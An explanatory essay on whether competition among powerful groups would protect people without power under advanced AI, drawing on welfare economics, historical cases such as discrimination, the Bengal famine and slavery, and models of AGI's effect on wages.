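# Does competition among the powerful protect everyone else under advanced AI?

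## What would it mean for competition to protect people without power?

Market competition and political rivalry have often benefited people who had little power. Employers competed for workers, shops competed for customers, and rulers who wanted taxes and soldiers had a reason to keep their subjects alive. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether this would continue under artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Whoever controlled such systems might no longer need anyone else's work, purchases, taxes or loyalty. Some writers expect law or continued rivalry to protect everyone else in that case, some rely on the goodwill of the powerful, and some expect no protection.

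Here, the dominant group is whoever controls most of the wealth, force or AI capacity. It could be a class of owners, a few firms, a state or AI systems themselves, and an argument that works for one of these may fail for another. Outsiders are people who are not in the dominant group and cannot make it do anything.

If a small group owned machines that did all the work, how would everyone else get food? *The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay, describes a group of 10,000 people who own all the AGI and all the robots. They could trade their machines' products with one another and ignore the rest of humanity, and their economy would still run well. The owners would be each other's customers, which answers the common objection that they would still need people to sell to. An owner who gave outsiders money to buy his goods would in effect be giving the goods away.

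Versions of this worry are two centuries old. In the third edition of his *Principles* (1821), the economist David Ricardo wrote that he had changed his mind about machinery and now thought it often very harmful to labourers. His follower J. R. McCulloch objected that people install machines only where they make goods cheaper, and that cheaper goods benefit every class. Ricardo replied, in a letter printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo, Vol. 8*, that people's wish to consume has no limit but that demand can still fall through "want of means of purchasing". He was considering machinery that reduced a country's total output, whereas AGI would presumably increase it, but his distinction between wanting a thing and being able to pay for it applies in both cases.

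### What Smith's butcher needs from his customers

The best-known case for relying on self-interest comes from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in the chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*. Smith wrote that we expect our dinner from the butcher's, the brewer's and the baker's regard to their own interest, not from their benevolence. His reason was as much about numbers as human nature, since a member of a civilised society always needs the help of great multitudes but has scarcely enough time in a whole life to win the friendship of a few people. Kindness could not feed a city even if most people in it were kind, but trade can, because every bargain has the form "Give me that which I want, and you shall have this which you want."

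So the argument assumes a buyer who has something the butcher wants. Smith knew that some people have nothing to offer. He described a spaniel performing for scraps at its master's dinner, and said that people sometimes fawn on one another in the same way. He also described a beggar who lives on charity but still trades for some of what he needs. The beggar buys food with money from one person and exchanges old clothes from another for clothes that suit him better. The butcher's self-interest helps him only after someone has given him something to trade.

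### An efficient market in which someone starves

The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is a formal counterpart to Smith's argument. Perrier (2026) states it in *Post-AGI Economies*: under some strong conditions, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and supply matches demand. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. The conditions are that everything that matters to people has a price, no trader is large enough to move prices, nobody's dealings have unpriced effects on others, and everyone always wants a little more of something.

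The proof starts from the fact that anything a person would prefer to what they bought must cost more than they had to spend, or they would have bought it. An arrangement better for someone and worse for nobody would therefore cost more, at market prices, than everything in the economy is worth, so the economy does not have enough goods for it. The proof applies equally whether people go without something by choice or because they cannot afford it.

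An economy of three people shows why this matters. Anna owns 12 sacks of grain, Boris owns 12 bundles of firewood, and Clara owns nothing. Anna and Boris each want both goods, so we score their satisfaction as sacks multiplied by bundles. Before trading, each scores zero. Anna trades six sacks for six of Boris's bundles, which leaves each of them with six of both and a score of 36. Clara needs one sack to live through the winter, but she has nothing to trade for it, so she starves.

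The outcome is Pareto efficient, since any grain for Clara has to come from Anna or Boris. If each gave up half a sack, their scores would fall from 36 to 33 and Clara would live. Pareto efficiency does not depend on how small their loss is compared with her gain. More competition would not help Clara either. Even if a hundred rival farmers pushed the price of grain down to a hundredth of its old level, she still could not pay it.

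Suppose next that Clara can work, and that a winter of her labour would bring in two extra sacks. Anna gains by hiring her at any wage below two sacks. If Boris could use her as well, the two of them will bid her wage up, so their rivalry helps her a great deal. Then someone builds a machine that does the same work for half a sack in upkeep. Clara's work is still useful, but neither employer will now pay her more than half a sack for it, and she needs a whole sack to stay alive.

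Textbook theory avoids such cases by assuming that everyone can survive without trading, as Coles and Hammond (1993) point out in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*. Since nobody has to accept a harmful trade, everyone then survives with trade too. Coles and Hammond drop the assumption and show that, with some technical changes, the efficiency theorem still holds, so starvation in their model is not a market failure.

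Their main example is a farming economy, which simple numbers can illustrate. Suppose a unit of food takes one plot of land and one unit of labour to grow. Each of 100 villagers can supply two units of labour and needs one unit of food to live. There are 150 plots; 50 villagers own three each and the other 50 own none. If all 100 survived, they would offer 200 units of labour, but the land can use only 150, so the wage would drop to zero. Under Coles and Hammond's formulas, the market instead settles at a wage that just keeps a full-time worker alive. The landowners eat 2.5 units each, and 25 of the landless find work and eat one unit each. The other 25 starve, although they are just as able and willing to work and the village grows enough food for 150 people.

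A tax of two thirds on land rent, shared out equally, would save everyone, leaving two units of food for each landowner and one for each landless villager. Dividing the land equally would also work. A food subsidy would achieve nothing, because in this model producers' prices rise to match the subsidy, taxes take back the difference, and consumers can buy exactly what they could buy before. (Coles and Hammond add that this last result depends on land and labour combining in fixed proportions.)

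The British economist James Meade explained this problem in lectures from 1964. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, he argued that a price both steers resources to their best use and sets the income of whoever sells them. The wage that steers labour to its best use reflects what one more worker would add to output, which can be close to nothing even where output per head is high. Meade's example was Mauritius, which had a crowded labour market and few owners of sugar estates. In the extreme case of such an economy, efficiency requires treating labour as free, so nearly all the income goes to the estate owners.

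The usual remedy in economic theory is to redistribute what people own and then let a competitive market operate. Under the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics, this can produce any Pareto-efficient outcome, including one in which everybody eats, given some regularity in preferences and technology. But the theorem gives owners no reason to agree to the redistribution, and Smith's beggar likewise depends on somebody making the first gift. In a companion paper from 2026, also called *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier argues that the remedy may fail for further reasons once AI systems are much more capable than the institutions around them. Such systems could plan faster than regulators can respond, and they could alter the preferences by which economists judge whether people are better off.

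### Four things that could protect outsiders

Clara might eat because somebody needs her. An employer may want her work, and a ruler may want her taxes or military service, or may just want her not to riot. Looking after people for such reasons is instrumental care, which lasts only as long as the benefit does. It fails when something cheaper supplies the same benefit, and this happens well before the person is useless, as the machine in the example shows. It also protects individuals only weakly, because an employer who needs labour does not need any particular labourer. *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that strikes, too, have no force where nobody wants the labour, and that revolts would fail because a robot army would never side with the crowd.

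Exit, the ability to leave one employer, seller or ruler for a rival, is the protection people usually mean when they speak of competition. It stops a single powerful party from keeping all the gains. It fails if rivals collude or close the border, or if they compete fiercely but none of them wants the person who is leaving. Clara is free to leave Anna for Boris, but that freedom is worth only what Boris would offer her. Economists say that a group can "block" an outcome if its members would do better by withdrawing and using what they own among themselves. The starving in Coles and Hammond's model cannot block anything because they have nothing to withdraw. Exit therefore mostly strengthens the position of people who are already needed. It also protects people who can leave and live independently. When wages in the model fall to zero, the survivors are the farmers with enough land to feed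 themselves.

Law can help or hurt people without power. In the three-person economy, a law that taxes rent and shares out the proceeds would save Clara, but property law keeps her from taking a sack of Anna's grain. Legal protection of existing property greatly helps people with savings or a plot of land but does very little for people with neither. Any law also needs people or machines to enforce it. If the dominant group controls the enforcers, the law lasts only while that group wants to keep it or cannot agree to change it. *The benevolence of the butcher* applies this to proposals to give every citizen shares in AI companies, and argues that the shares would not protect their holders unless the holders also had some actual control over the machines.

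The last of the four is care for its own sake, which means that people look after others because their welfare matters to them, even when this leaves them worse off. It is the only one that requires nothing from Clara. But people may care too little to accept the expense, may not care about strangers, or may lose their position to people who don't care. Even widespread sympathy may achieve little, for a reason that Coles and Hammond take from earlier work on charity. If Anna and Boris would both like Clara to live, each would prefer the other to pay, so she may starve even though both wish her well. Taxation solves that problem where a government exists to collect the tax, so it is often through law that care helps outsiders.

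These protections depend on one another, so it is hard to tell which of them is protecting people at a given moment. One way to find out is to suppose that the powerful do not care about other people at all, and see which protections remain. Being needed would still protect people while the need lasted, and so would being able to leave. Law would protect them only if some members of the dominant group gained from enforcing it, perhaps because it also protected those members from one another.

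### Reliable, accidental and absent care

Suppose that Anna does feed Clara each winter. She may do it because Clara's life matters to her. The care shown by the powerful is then reliable, and Anna would go on feeding Clara after the machine arrived. Or Anna may want a healthy worker at harvest time. Clara is just as well fed, but the care is accidental and ends when the machine comes. On a third view, care from the powerful is absent, and outsiders have only what they managed to produce, take or insist on for themselves.

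While Clara is useful, reliable care and accidental care look the same from outside, since both would produce generous wages. Evidence about how the powerful treat people who are no longer useful to them is much more informative. The same view need not apply to every dominant group. Someone could think care is reliable in most individual people, accidental in firms, and absent in a misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend.

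The views differ on how much competition among the powerful matters. If care is reliable, competition is helpful but not necessary. If care is accidental, competition matters a great deal until outsiders stop being useful, and very little afterwards. If care is absent, outsiders are safe only so far as they can support or defend themselves, or can find someone powerful who profits from defending them.

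### Better off in what sense?

Many disagreements on this subject come from people measuring different things. Absolute welfare is what a person has, such as food, health and safety. Relative standing is how that compares with what others have. Political influence is the ability to affect the decisions that determine both. These can move in opposite directions. Suppose outsiders today receive 50 out of a total income of 100. AGI then multiplies the total a hundredfold, to 10,000, and the outsiders' share drops to 2 per cent. They now receive 200, four times what they had. Two writers who agree on these figures can still describe the outcome differently, one as the greatest improvement in living standards in history and the other as dispossession.

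Meade worried about both kinds of loss, asking what would happen when nearly all output went to a few property owners and the mass of workers were "relatively (or even absolutely) worse off than before". His estimates for the United Kingdom in 1959 show how the relative loss comes about. The richest 5 per cent of people received about 66 per cent of all income from property but only 17 per cent of earnings. Earnings made up 85 per cent of total income, so the group's share of the total was 24 per cent. If automation cut earnings to 75 per cent of total income and nothing else changed, that share would rise to 29 per cent, and if earnings disappeared, his formula would put it at 66 per cent. The share could rise in this way even while everyone grew richer. Meade feared something worse, a society he called the Brave New Capitalists' Paradise, in which a few immensely rich owners employ an impoverished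 population as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. Those owners still need people as servants, but capable robots could do that work too.

Influence is harder to place on the scale. Perrier counts rights and freedom of choice as part of welfare itself, following philosophers and economists who judge a life by what a person can do and be, as well as what they consume. By that standard, well-fed people with no say in how they live have already lost some welfare. Even if only food and health counted, influence would still matter for a practical reason. The outsiders who receive 200 may be comfortable this year, but without influence they cannot stop the dominant group from cutting the payment to 20 next year.

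## When has competition among the powerful protected outsiders in the past?

Competition among employers, empires and governments has at times greatly improved the lives of people with little power. At other times it has done nothing for them, or has made it profitable to treat them badly. Economists have looked especially closely at employers who are prejudiced against some of the people they could hire.

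### Employers who pay for their prejudice

The Chicago economist Gary Becker argued in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) that prejudice costs an employer money. Suppose two groups of workers are equally good at a job, but prejudice has pushed one group's wage down to $11.25 an hour while the other earns $15. A firm with 100 employees could make an extra $750,000 a year by hiring from the cheaper group, according to The Stream's *In the Market, Discrimination is Expensive*. (The sum assumes that each employee works 2,000 hours.)

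In Becker's model, an employer who would give up $2 an hour to avoid the cheaper workers hires them anyway, because doing so saves $3.75. An employer who would give up $5 refuses to hire them and earns less. The first firm can then undercut the second and take its customers. As firms like the first grow, they bid against one another for the cheaper workers, whose wage rises towards $15 even if nobody becomes less prejudiced.

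Discriminating costs a group more when it excludes more people. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) observed that white Americans were nine times as numerous as black Americans and had much more capital per head. Discrimination therefore hardly lowered white incomes, though it could greatly lower black ones. In South Africa, where black people outnumbered white people by four or five to one, discrimination was expensive for whites too, and Becker thought this helped to explain why apartheid broke down.

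Until the 1970s only twelve American states let banks open branches freely across the state, so many local banks faced little competition and earned unusually high profits. States lifted the restrictions at different times over the next 25 years, so economists could compare bank employees with other workers in the same state and with bank employees in states that had not yet changed their rules. *The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan, 2001) found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12 per cent after deregulation and women's by only 3 per cent. The banks had evidently been sharing their extra profits with their staff, mostly with the men. *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* (Black, 1999) found that women's share of managerial jobs also rose by about four percentage points.

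This was only a relative gain, since women's average pay in banking fell too. Black also reports a study of manufacturing with similarly mixed results. In industries that a few firms had dominated, a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of imports narrowed the unexplained pay gap between men and women by about 6.6 per cent, compared with industries that were already competitive. But trade overall lowered women's wages relative to men's, and the fall in discrimination offset only part of that loss.

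The evidence on race fits Becker's theory more closely. Bank deregulation made lending cheaper and better, which helped new firms start in every kind of business. In *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America*, Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov (2014) studied how this affected black men's wages. They measured each state's prejudice by comparing the number of interracial marriages in the 1970 census with the number they would expect from the state's population. In the more prejudiced half of the states, deregulation removed about a third of the racial wage gap within five years. It had no such effect in the other half, although new firms appeared there too. If deregulation had simply helped low-paid workers, black men's relative wages should have risen in both halves.

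However, more credit does not always increase competition. In a preliminary paper, Avenancio-León (2019) found that in some industries more credit mainly enriched established firms, which passed the gains disproportionately to men. The gender pay gap still shrank overall, but men and women became more concentrated in different industries.

Becker's theory also predicts that discriminating firms will tend to fail. Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, followed 29,935 new Austrian firms, treating a low share of women relative to the industry as a sign of prejudice. Firms in the lowest quarter closed about 18 months sooner than firms with a typical share, in a sample where the median firm lasted a little over six years. Those that survived tended to hire more women over time. Even so, the pay gap between Austrian men and women had hardly moved for decades. A possible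 explanation, based on Weber and Zulehner's model, is that new employers keep arriving without knowing what their prejudice will cost them.

A small study measured discrimination directly. In 2004 researchers sent matched black, white and Latino applicants with equivalent invented CVs to employers in New York. Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, looked up 139 of those employers six years later and found that 36 per cent of the ones that had discriminated against the black applicant had closed, against 17 per cent of the rest. Pager did not conclude that discrimination caused the closures. Managers who hire on gut feeling may make other decisions the same way.

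### Prejudiced customers and segregation laws

Becker did not expect competition to end all discrimination. In his Nobel lecture, he called customers and fellow employees far more important sources of discrimination than employers, and he saw no general reason for competition to stop those groups from discriminating. Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker saw the scourge of discrimination* (2015) points out that competition among employers also can't make up for worse schooling, because the harm occurs before people look for work.

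When customers are prejudiced, competition can exclude outsiders instead of protecting them. Suppose a cinema sells 100 tickets a night to white customers and would sell 20 more by admitting black customers. If 30 of the white customers would then go to a segregated cinema across the street, even an owner with no prejudice would lose money by doing this. If there were no other cinema in town, most of those 30 might grumble but stay, and the owner would then gain from the change.

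Most cinemas in Washington, DC excluded black customers in the early 1950s, although no law seems to have required it. In June 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had to enforce two forgotten laws of the 1870s against segregation. Weekly takings then fell by 11 per cent relative to cinemas in 25 other cities, according to a working paper that the economist David Henderson described on Econlib. Takings should have risen if the owners had been indulging their own prejudice at the expense of profit. Henderson had believed that segregation would have been a small problem without laws requiring it, and he wrote that the study had changed his mind. *Why Did Firms Practice Segregation?* (Gil and Marion, 2022), the published version, also concludes that customers' prejudice was a primary cause. In Savannah, Georgia, three cinemas opened to everyone on 3 June 1963 and announced a return to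 segregation the next day after white residents objected (Equal Justice Initiative, *Following White Protests, Movie Theaters Retreat from Integration and Reinstate Anti-Black Discrimination*).

The *Green Books*, travel guides that listed businesses willing to serve black motorists between 1936 and 1966, allow a national test. In *The Evolution of Access to Public Accommodations in the United States*, Cook, Jones and colleagues used deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War as a source of chance variation in counties' racial make-up. A 10 per cent rise in the black share of the population increased the share of hotels that did not discriminate by 2.2 per cent, of restaurants by 0.6 per cent and of petrol stations by 0.2 per cent. At that rate, they calculate, it would have taken several world wars to open even a quarter of an area's businesses to black customers. They conclude that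 federal law, which came with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, was necessary.

*Competition and Consumer Discrimination* (Jones, Logan and colleagues, 2025) also compares markets with more and less competition. The number of businesses that served everyone grew most where there was least competition, because white customers there had few other places to go. Black customers also paid more, because fewer businesses admitted them, and those that did competed less on price.

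Streetcars are the best-known case on the other side. Around 1900, southern cities and states began ordering streetcar companies to separate passengers by race. Roback (1986), in *The Political Economy of Segregation*, found that the companies had not asked for these laws and sometimes resisted them. Companies in Augusta, Savannah, Atlanta, Mobile and Jacksonville refused to enforce the laws, some for as long as fifteen years. Black passengers had some power because they could boycott the cars. In Jacksonville in 1901, cab drivers offered to carry them across the city for the streetcar fare.

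Streetcars may have differed from cinemas because white passengers had no other line to switch to, while dividing the cars cost the companies money. Equal treatment was therefore more profitable for a time. But as officials increased the pressure, defying the law became more expensive than losing black passengers, and the companies gave in one after another.

### Native nations between France and Britain

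Rival empires can compete for allies much as firms compete for workers. *The Middle Ground* (1991), by the historian Richard White, describes this competition around the Great Lakes between 1650 and 1815. France claimed the region but had far too few soldiers and settlers to rule it. It needed the Native nations there to supply furs and to fight the British and their allies. Those nations called the French governor Onontio, addressed him as father, and expected a father to give presents, settle quarrels and compensate the families of the dead. French officials often complained about the expense but paid it, because a neglected ally could turn to British traders, whose goods were usually cheaper.

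But changing sides was dangerous. In the late 1740s a Miami leader named Memeskia broke with the French and founded a town at Pickawillany, in what is now Ohio, to trade with the British. In 1752 Ottawa and Ojibwe fighters allied with France destroyed the town and killed him.

After France lost Canada in 1760, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, saw no reason to keep securing Native friendship with presents, so he cut them back and restricted the supply of gunpowder. In 1763 Native forces rose against the British in Pontiac's War and took eight forts. Britain then resumed giving presents and took over much of the French governor's role. No rival empire was competing for these nations' allegiance by then, and they recovered part of their position because they could still fight.

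A second rivalry began when the United States became independent, because Britain kept forts on the American side of the lakes and supplied the nations resisting American settlement. But when American troops beat a Native confederacy at Fallen Timbers in 1794 and the defeated fighters fled to a nearby British fort, its commander shut the gates to avoid starting a war with the United States. Britain fought beside Native allies again in the War of 1812, then stopped competing for them. White ends his history there, when the Americans no longer had to bargain. Settlers had little use for these nations as hunters or soldiers and wanted their land.

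### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

War between states has also raised taxes on the rich. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in twenty countries over two centuries for *Taxing the Rich* (2016). They found that wars fought with mass armies reliably led governments to tax the rich heavily, but the spread of voting rights and high inequality did not. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, and it reached 94 per cent in 1944.

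The need for money alone does not explain why governments at war took so much from the rich. Scheve and Stasavage think the reason was an argument about fairness. The state was conscripting the sons of poorer families while people with capital stayed at home and often profited from the war, so campaigners demanded a "conscription of wealth". A more cynical explanation is that governments feared mutiny and revolution, especially after 1917. The two explanations are hard to separate because both apply only when a state needs millions of ordinary people to fight.

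On either reading, the effect should fade when armies shrink, and it did. Railways had made it possible to move and feed armies of millions, and precise modern weapons later made such armies less useful. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and its top income tax rate fell from 70 per cent that year to 28 per cent by 1988. Other things changed too, including ideas about taxes and growth, so the end of conscription was at most one cause. The gains also went well beyond the men who had served, because taxes and the programmes they paid for continued for decades after each war.

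### Civil rights and the Cold War

The Cold War helped black Americans in a different way, because the American government wanted the good opinion of people abroad. The legal historian Mary Dudziak describes this in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000). The United States and the Soviet Union were competing for influence in Asia and Africa, where many countries were becoming independent and newspapers reported American lynchings and segregation in detail. In a 1952 brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills." After the Court ruled against school segregation in May 1954, the government's foreign radio service quickly broadcast the news in 34 languages.

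Foreign attention could also save an individual. In 1958, people around the world protested an Alabama court's death sentence for Jimmy Wilson, a black man convicted of robbing a white woman of less than two dollars. The US Secretary of State wrote to the governor about the damage the case was doing abroad, and the governor commuted the sentence.

This kind of protection covered only what foreign audiences could see. Dudziak argues that the government had a strong interest in laws it could point to and much less interest in black Americans' housing, jobs and incomes. The government also tried to silence people who described American racism to foreigners, and in 1950 it took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport. By the late 1960s the main laws had passed and foreign critics were more concerned with Vietnam, so the pressure weakened. Even at its height, rivalry was only one of several causes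 of reform. The civil rights movement forced politicians to deal with the issue at home, and black voters in northern cities had become important to both parties.

### Bengal in 1943

Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943 and the epidemics that followed. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that a lack of food was not the main cause of the famine. By his estimate, Bengal's food supply in 1943 was about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, but 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

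Sen's explanation rests on what he called entitlements, the range of goods a person can legally obtain with what they own, whether by growing food, selling something, working for wages or claiming help from the state. People starve when that range no longer includes enough food, which can happen even if the harvest has not changed. In Calcutta the wholesale price of rice rose from 13 or 14 rupees per maund (about 37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees in August 1943. Military spending and speculative buying drove much of the rise. Someone whose wage had not changed could buy little more than a third as much rice as before. Farm labourers and fishermen died in large numbers, while peasants who grew their own rice did much better.

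Competition among many buyers for Bengal's rice priced the labourers out. But the government and large employers supplied cheap rice to workers in Calcutta's factories, docks and railways, whose labour the war effort needed, and most of the people who died on the city's streets had come in from the countryside. The grain market was not entirely free, since other Indian provinces had banned exports. A defender of markets can fairly say that open trade would have brought more rice to Bengal, but merchants would have sold it to whoever could pay.

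Later critics have disputed Sen's figures. Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that the crop estimates Sen relied on were too poor to rule out a serious shortage. In 2003 the historian Mark Tauger used records from rice research stations to argue that a fungal disease had damaged the harvest of late 1942 far more than official estimates indicated. Cormac Ó Gráda, in *Eating People Is Wrong* (2015), also accepts that food was short, and blames the British authorities for putting the war ahead of famine relief and refusing to spare enough ships for imports.

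If these critics are right, Bengal needed more food from outside, and redistributing what it had would not have saved everyone. Sen's account of who died still mostly holds, because the price of rice determined who went without it, regardless of why the price had risen. The lesson for outsiders is almost the same on both views. The labourers could not pay, and the government that could have brought in food for them had other priorities.

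### Slavery in a competitive cotton market

Adam Smith thought that free workers were cheaper than slaves in the end, because a person who can own nothing has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible. If he had been right about cotton, competition would gradually have ruined the slave owners of the American South. Alfred Conrad and John Meyer tested this in *The Economics of Slavery in the Ante Bellum South* (1958), treating the purchase of a slave as an investment. They estimated a return of about 4.5 to 8 per cent a year on typical cotton land and 10 per cent or more on the best, which compared well with other investments at the time. By 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved in the South. Economists still argue over how efficient the plantations were, but few now think that slavery was about to collapse from its own costs.

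Planters competed hard with one another for labour, but this did not help enslaved labourers. Suppose a field worker produces $150 a year more than he costs to keep. If he is free, planters who want him will bid up his wage, and most of the $150 ends up with him. If he is a slave, they bid for the right to own him. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, and ignoring the risk that he dies or escapes, his price rises towards $1,500, all of which goes to the seller. (A young male field hand in New Orleans sold for about $1,800 in 1860.) The more useful he becomes, the more his owner will spend to stop him leaving. Some enslaved people saved money and bought their freedom, but southern states made this steadily harder, and the federal Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to help return those who escaped.

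Slave owners had a financial reason to keep workers alive, so slavery also shows how people are treated when they are cared for only because they are useful. The economic historian Richard Steckel reconstructed the health of slave children from records of their heights and deaths, and published his main results in 1986. He estimated that about 350 of every 1,000 babies died in their first year, roughly twice the rate for the American population as a whole. The survivors were extremely short for their age until about ten, and then began to catch up. Steckel attributed this to owners feeding children poorly, with little meat, and improving their diet when they started to work. Pregnant women stayed in the fields until close to the birth. Owners provided little for children who were years away from working, even though those children would become valuable to them.

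### Usefulness, law and conscience

The women in American banks, the streetcar passengers, the conscripts and the Native nations all had something that powerful people wanted. So did the slaves, whose labour was worth more than that of most free workers, but they got almost nothing for it because they could not legally refuse an owner or accept a better offer. Competition for useful people raises the value of what they provide, but someone else takes that value unless those people have the legal right or the force to keep it.

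Law therefore mattered even where outsiders' usefulness seems to explain how they were treated, and it could either harm or protect them. It forced streetcar companies to segregate Black passengers, whose fares they wanted, and sixty years later it forced restaurants to serve Black customers they had profited from turning away. The later law came partly from pressure on people in power, because protesters had made segregation difficult to maintain and Soviet propaganda had made it embarrassing.

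Cases where conscience alone protected outsiders are harder to identify, because people who also had a selfish reason to act seldom said whether they would have acted without it. The clearest example is probably Britain's abolition of slavery in most of its empire in 1833. The historian Seymour Drescher has shown that the British slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807, and hundreds of thousands of people with no money at stake signed petitions against slavery itself. To end slavery, Parliament paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. The people they had enslaved received none of the money, and most had to keep working for their former masters without pay for several more years.

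Nearly all the outsiders in these cases could still work, fight, buy something or embarrass a government. The landless labourers of Bengal came closest to having nothing that anyone would pay for, and neither the merchants nor the government kept them alive.

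## Could ordinary people still earn or own a living in a competitive AI economy?

Most people live by selling their work. *The benevolence of the butcher* describes a scenario in which 10,000 people own all the AGI and robots and no longer need to buy anyone else's work. Earlier machines multiplied what a worker could make, sometimes a thousandfold, but they made nothing without workers, so factory owners still needed them. A robot that can do the whole job removes that need. Society could in principle build AGI but not robots, which would keep people in demand as farmers and miners. But people who had failed to stop themselves from building AGI would probably build the robots too.

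In this scenario, the other eight billion people could still work for one another as they do now. If they kept enough land, energy and tools, they would be about as well off as today, however rich the owners became. But both groups buy in the same markets. Owners who want land for solar panels, mines and data centres could outbid farmers for it, much as other buyers outbid Bengal's labourers for rice in 1943. Ordinary people could then become poorer without anyone stealing from them.

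### How wages can fall while output soars

A simple model shows what AGI might do to pay. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from a research group that studies trends in AI, starts with a formula that economists often use for a country's output:

Y = A · L^a · K^b

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is physical capital (such as factories, roads and machines) and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. If a is 0.6, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent.

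A firm will not pay a worker more than that worker adds to output, and if it pays less, a rival can profitably offer more. In a competitive market the wage therefore equals what one extra unit of labour would add, which is the derivative of output with respect to L:

wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b

The exponent a − 1 is negative, so the wage falls as labour becomes more plentiful. AGI that can do any job would in effect add to the supply of labour, and firms could expand that supply as fast as they could make computers and robots.

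Suppose that a is 0.6 and that AGI increases the supply of labour a thousandfold while capital and technology stay the same. The wage falls to 1000^−0.4, or about 6 per cent, of its previous level, while output grows 63-fold. An economy that used to produce 100 and pay its workers 60 would now produce about 6,300 and pay all its human workers less than 4. The owners of the AI workers would receive about 3,780 in wages. Restoring the human workers' old pay would take less than 1 per cent of output, but no employer would have a reason to pay it.

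In practice AGI would also build factories. If capital grows a thousandfold too, and b is 0.3, the wage is multiplied by 1000^−0.1 and falls to about half, while the economy grows to 500 times its old size. The wage falls because a and b add up to only 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the share of land and other things that nobody can make more of, so each worker and machine has less of them to use. If a and b added up to exactly 1, increasing labour and capital together would leave the wage unchanged.

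Better technology pushes wages up. To keep wages from falling, A would have to rise 16-fold in the example with fixed capital, but only double in the one where capital keeps pace. If AGI labour and capital both doubled every year, technology would have to improve by about 7 per cent a year to hold wages steady. That is several times the usual rate in rich countries, though millions of AI researchers might make it possible. Epoch AI thinks that technology could stay ahead for many years. It could not stay ahead for ever, because even 1 per cent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

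Before the Industrial Revolution, population usually grew fast enough to cancel out improvements in technology, and wages stayed close to what people needed to survive. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because workers died and labour became scarce again. AGI would remove this floor. If firms kept adding AI workers as long as it was profitable, wages would fall towards the cost of running an AI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person. Epoch AI puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. The formula does not give dates, so these odds are guesses about how long improvements in technology will outpace growth in the number of AI workers.

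### Comparative advantage and the working horse

Many economists think the formula is wrong to treat people and AGI as interchangeable. People would probably be worse than AGI at everything, but by a smaller margin at some things than others. They would therefore have a comparative advantage in something, meaning they would give up less of other goods to produce it than AGI would. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, points out that less skilled workers have competed for centuries with a growing number of people who are better than them at any job, yet their incomes have risen a great deal. A brilliant engineer can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so it makes sense to leave the assembly line to someone else.

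Suppose a man and an AI live on separate islands, each with ten units of raw material. The man can turn one unit into 1 paperclip or 2 staples, and the AI can turn it into 3 of either. To make one staple, the man gives up half a paperclip and the AI gives up a whole one, so he has the comparative advantage in staples. On his own he could make 10 paperclips. If he makes 20 staples instead and trades them for 15 of the AI's paperclips, he ends up with five more. The AI gains too, because it would have had to give up 20 paperclips to make those staples itself.

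Now suppose the man and the AI live on one island and have to buy their material in the same market. The man needs one unit a day to stay alive. The AI takes one unit to build and one unit a day to run, and anybody may build one. Each can process a unit of material an hour. An AI working round the clock uses 25 units a day, including its upkeep, to make 72 staples, so competition pushes the price of a staple down to about 0.35 units of material. The man turns a whole unit into two staples, which are worth only 0.69 units, so he loses nearly a third of the value of the material he works on. An employer would lose money even if he worked for nothing, so he starves despite still having a comparative advantage in staples.

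The two cases differ in what is scarce. On the shared island, material is scarce but AI workers are not, because firms can always build another. If AI workers were scarce and material were plentiful, an employer would pay the man for two more staples an hour. Tabarrok must be right that AIs will face constraints, as brilliant people do, but only some constraints help human workers. A shortage of AIs would keep people in demand, while a shortage of land or energy would make people more expensive to support. Brilliant people also differ from AIs in that they have always cost about as much to feed as anyone else and take some twenty years to raise.

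Comparative advantage guarantees that two parties who trade will do at least as well as they would have done alone, but that may still be badly. Someone with no land or materials could not have survived alone. The man on the shared island would be safe if he owned two units of material a day, because he could eat one and exchange the other for almost three staples, more than he could have made from it himself.

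In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark described how engines took over much of the work done by horses in Britain. The number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark observed that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

In a later post comparing people with horses, Tabarrok argues that engines replaced horses almost perfectly, whereas people can learn new jobs and use new machines. He also expects people to own the AIs and spend the proceeds on one another's services. But he accepts that higher wages are not certain, and people who own no AI would benefit little from other people's ownership of it.

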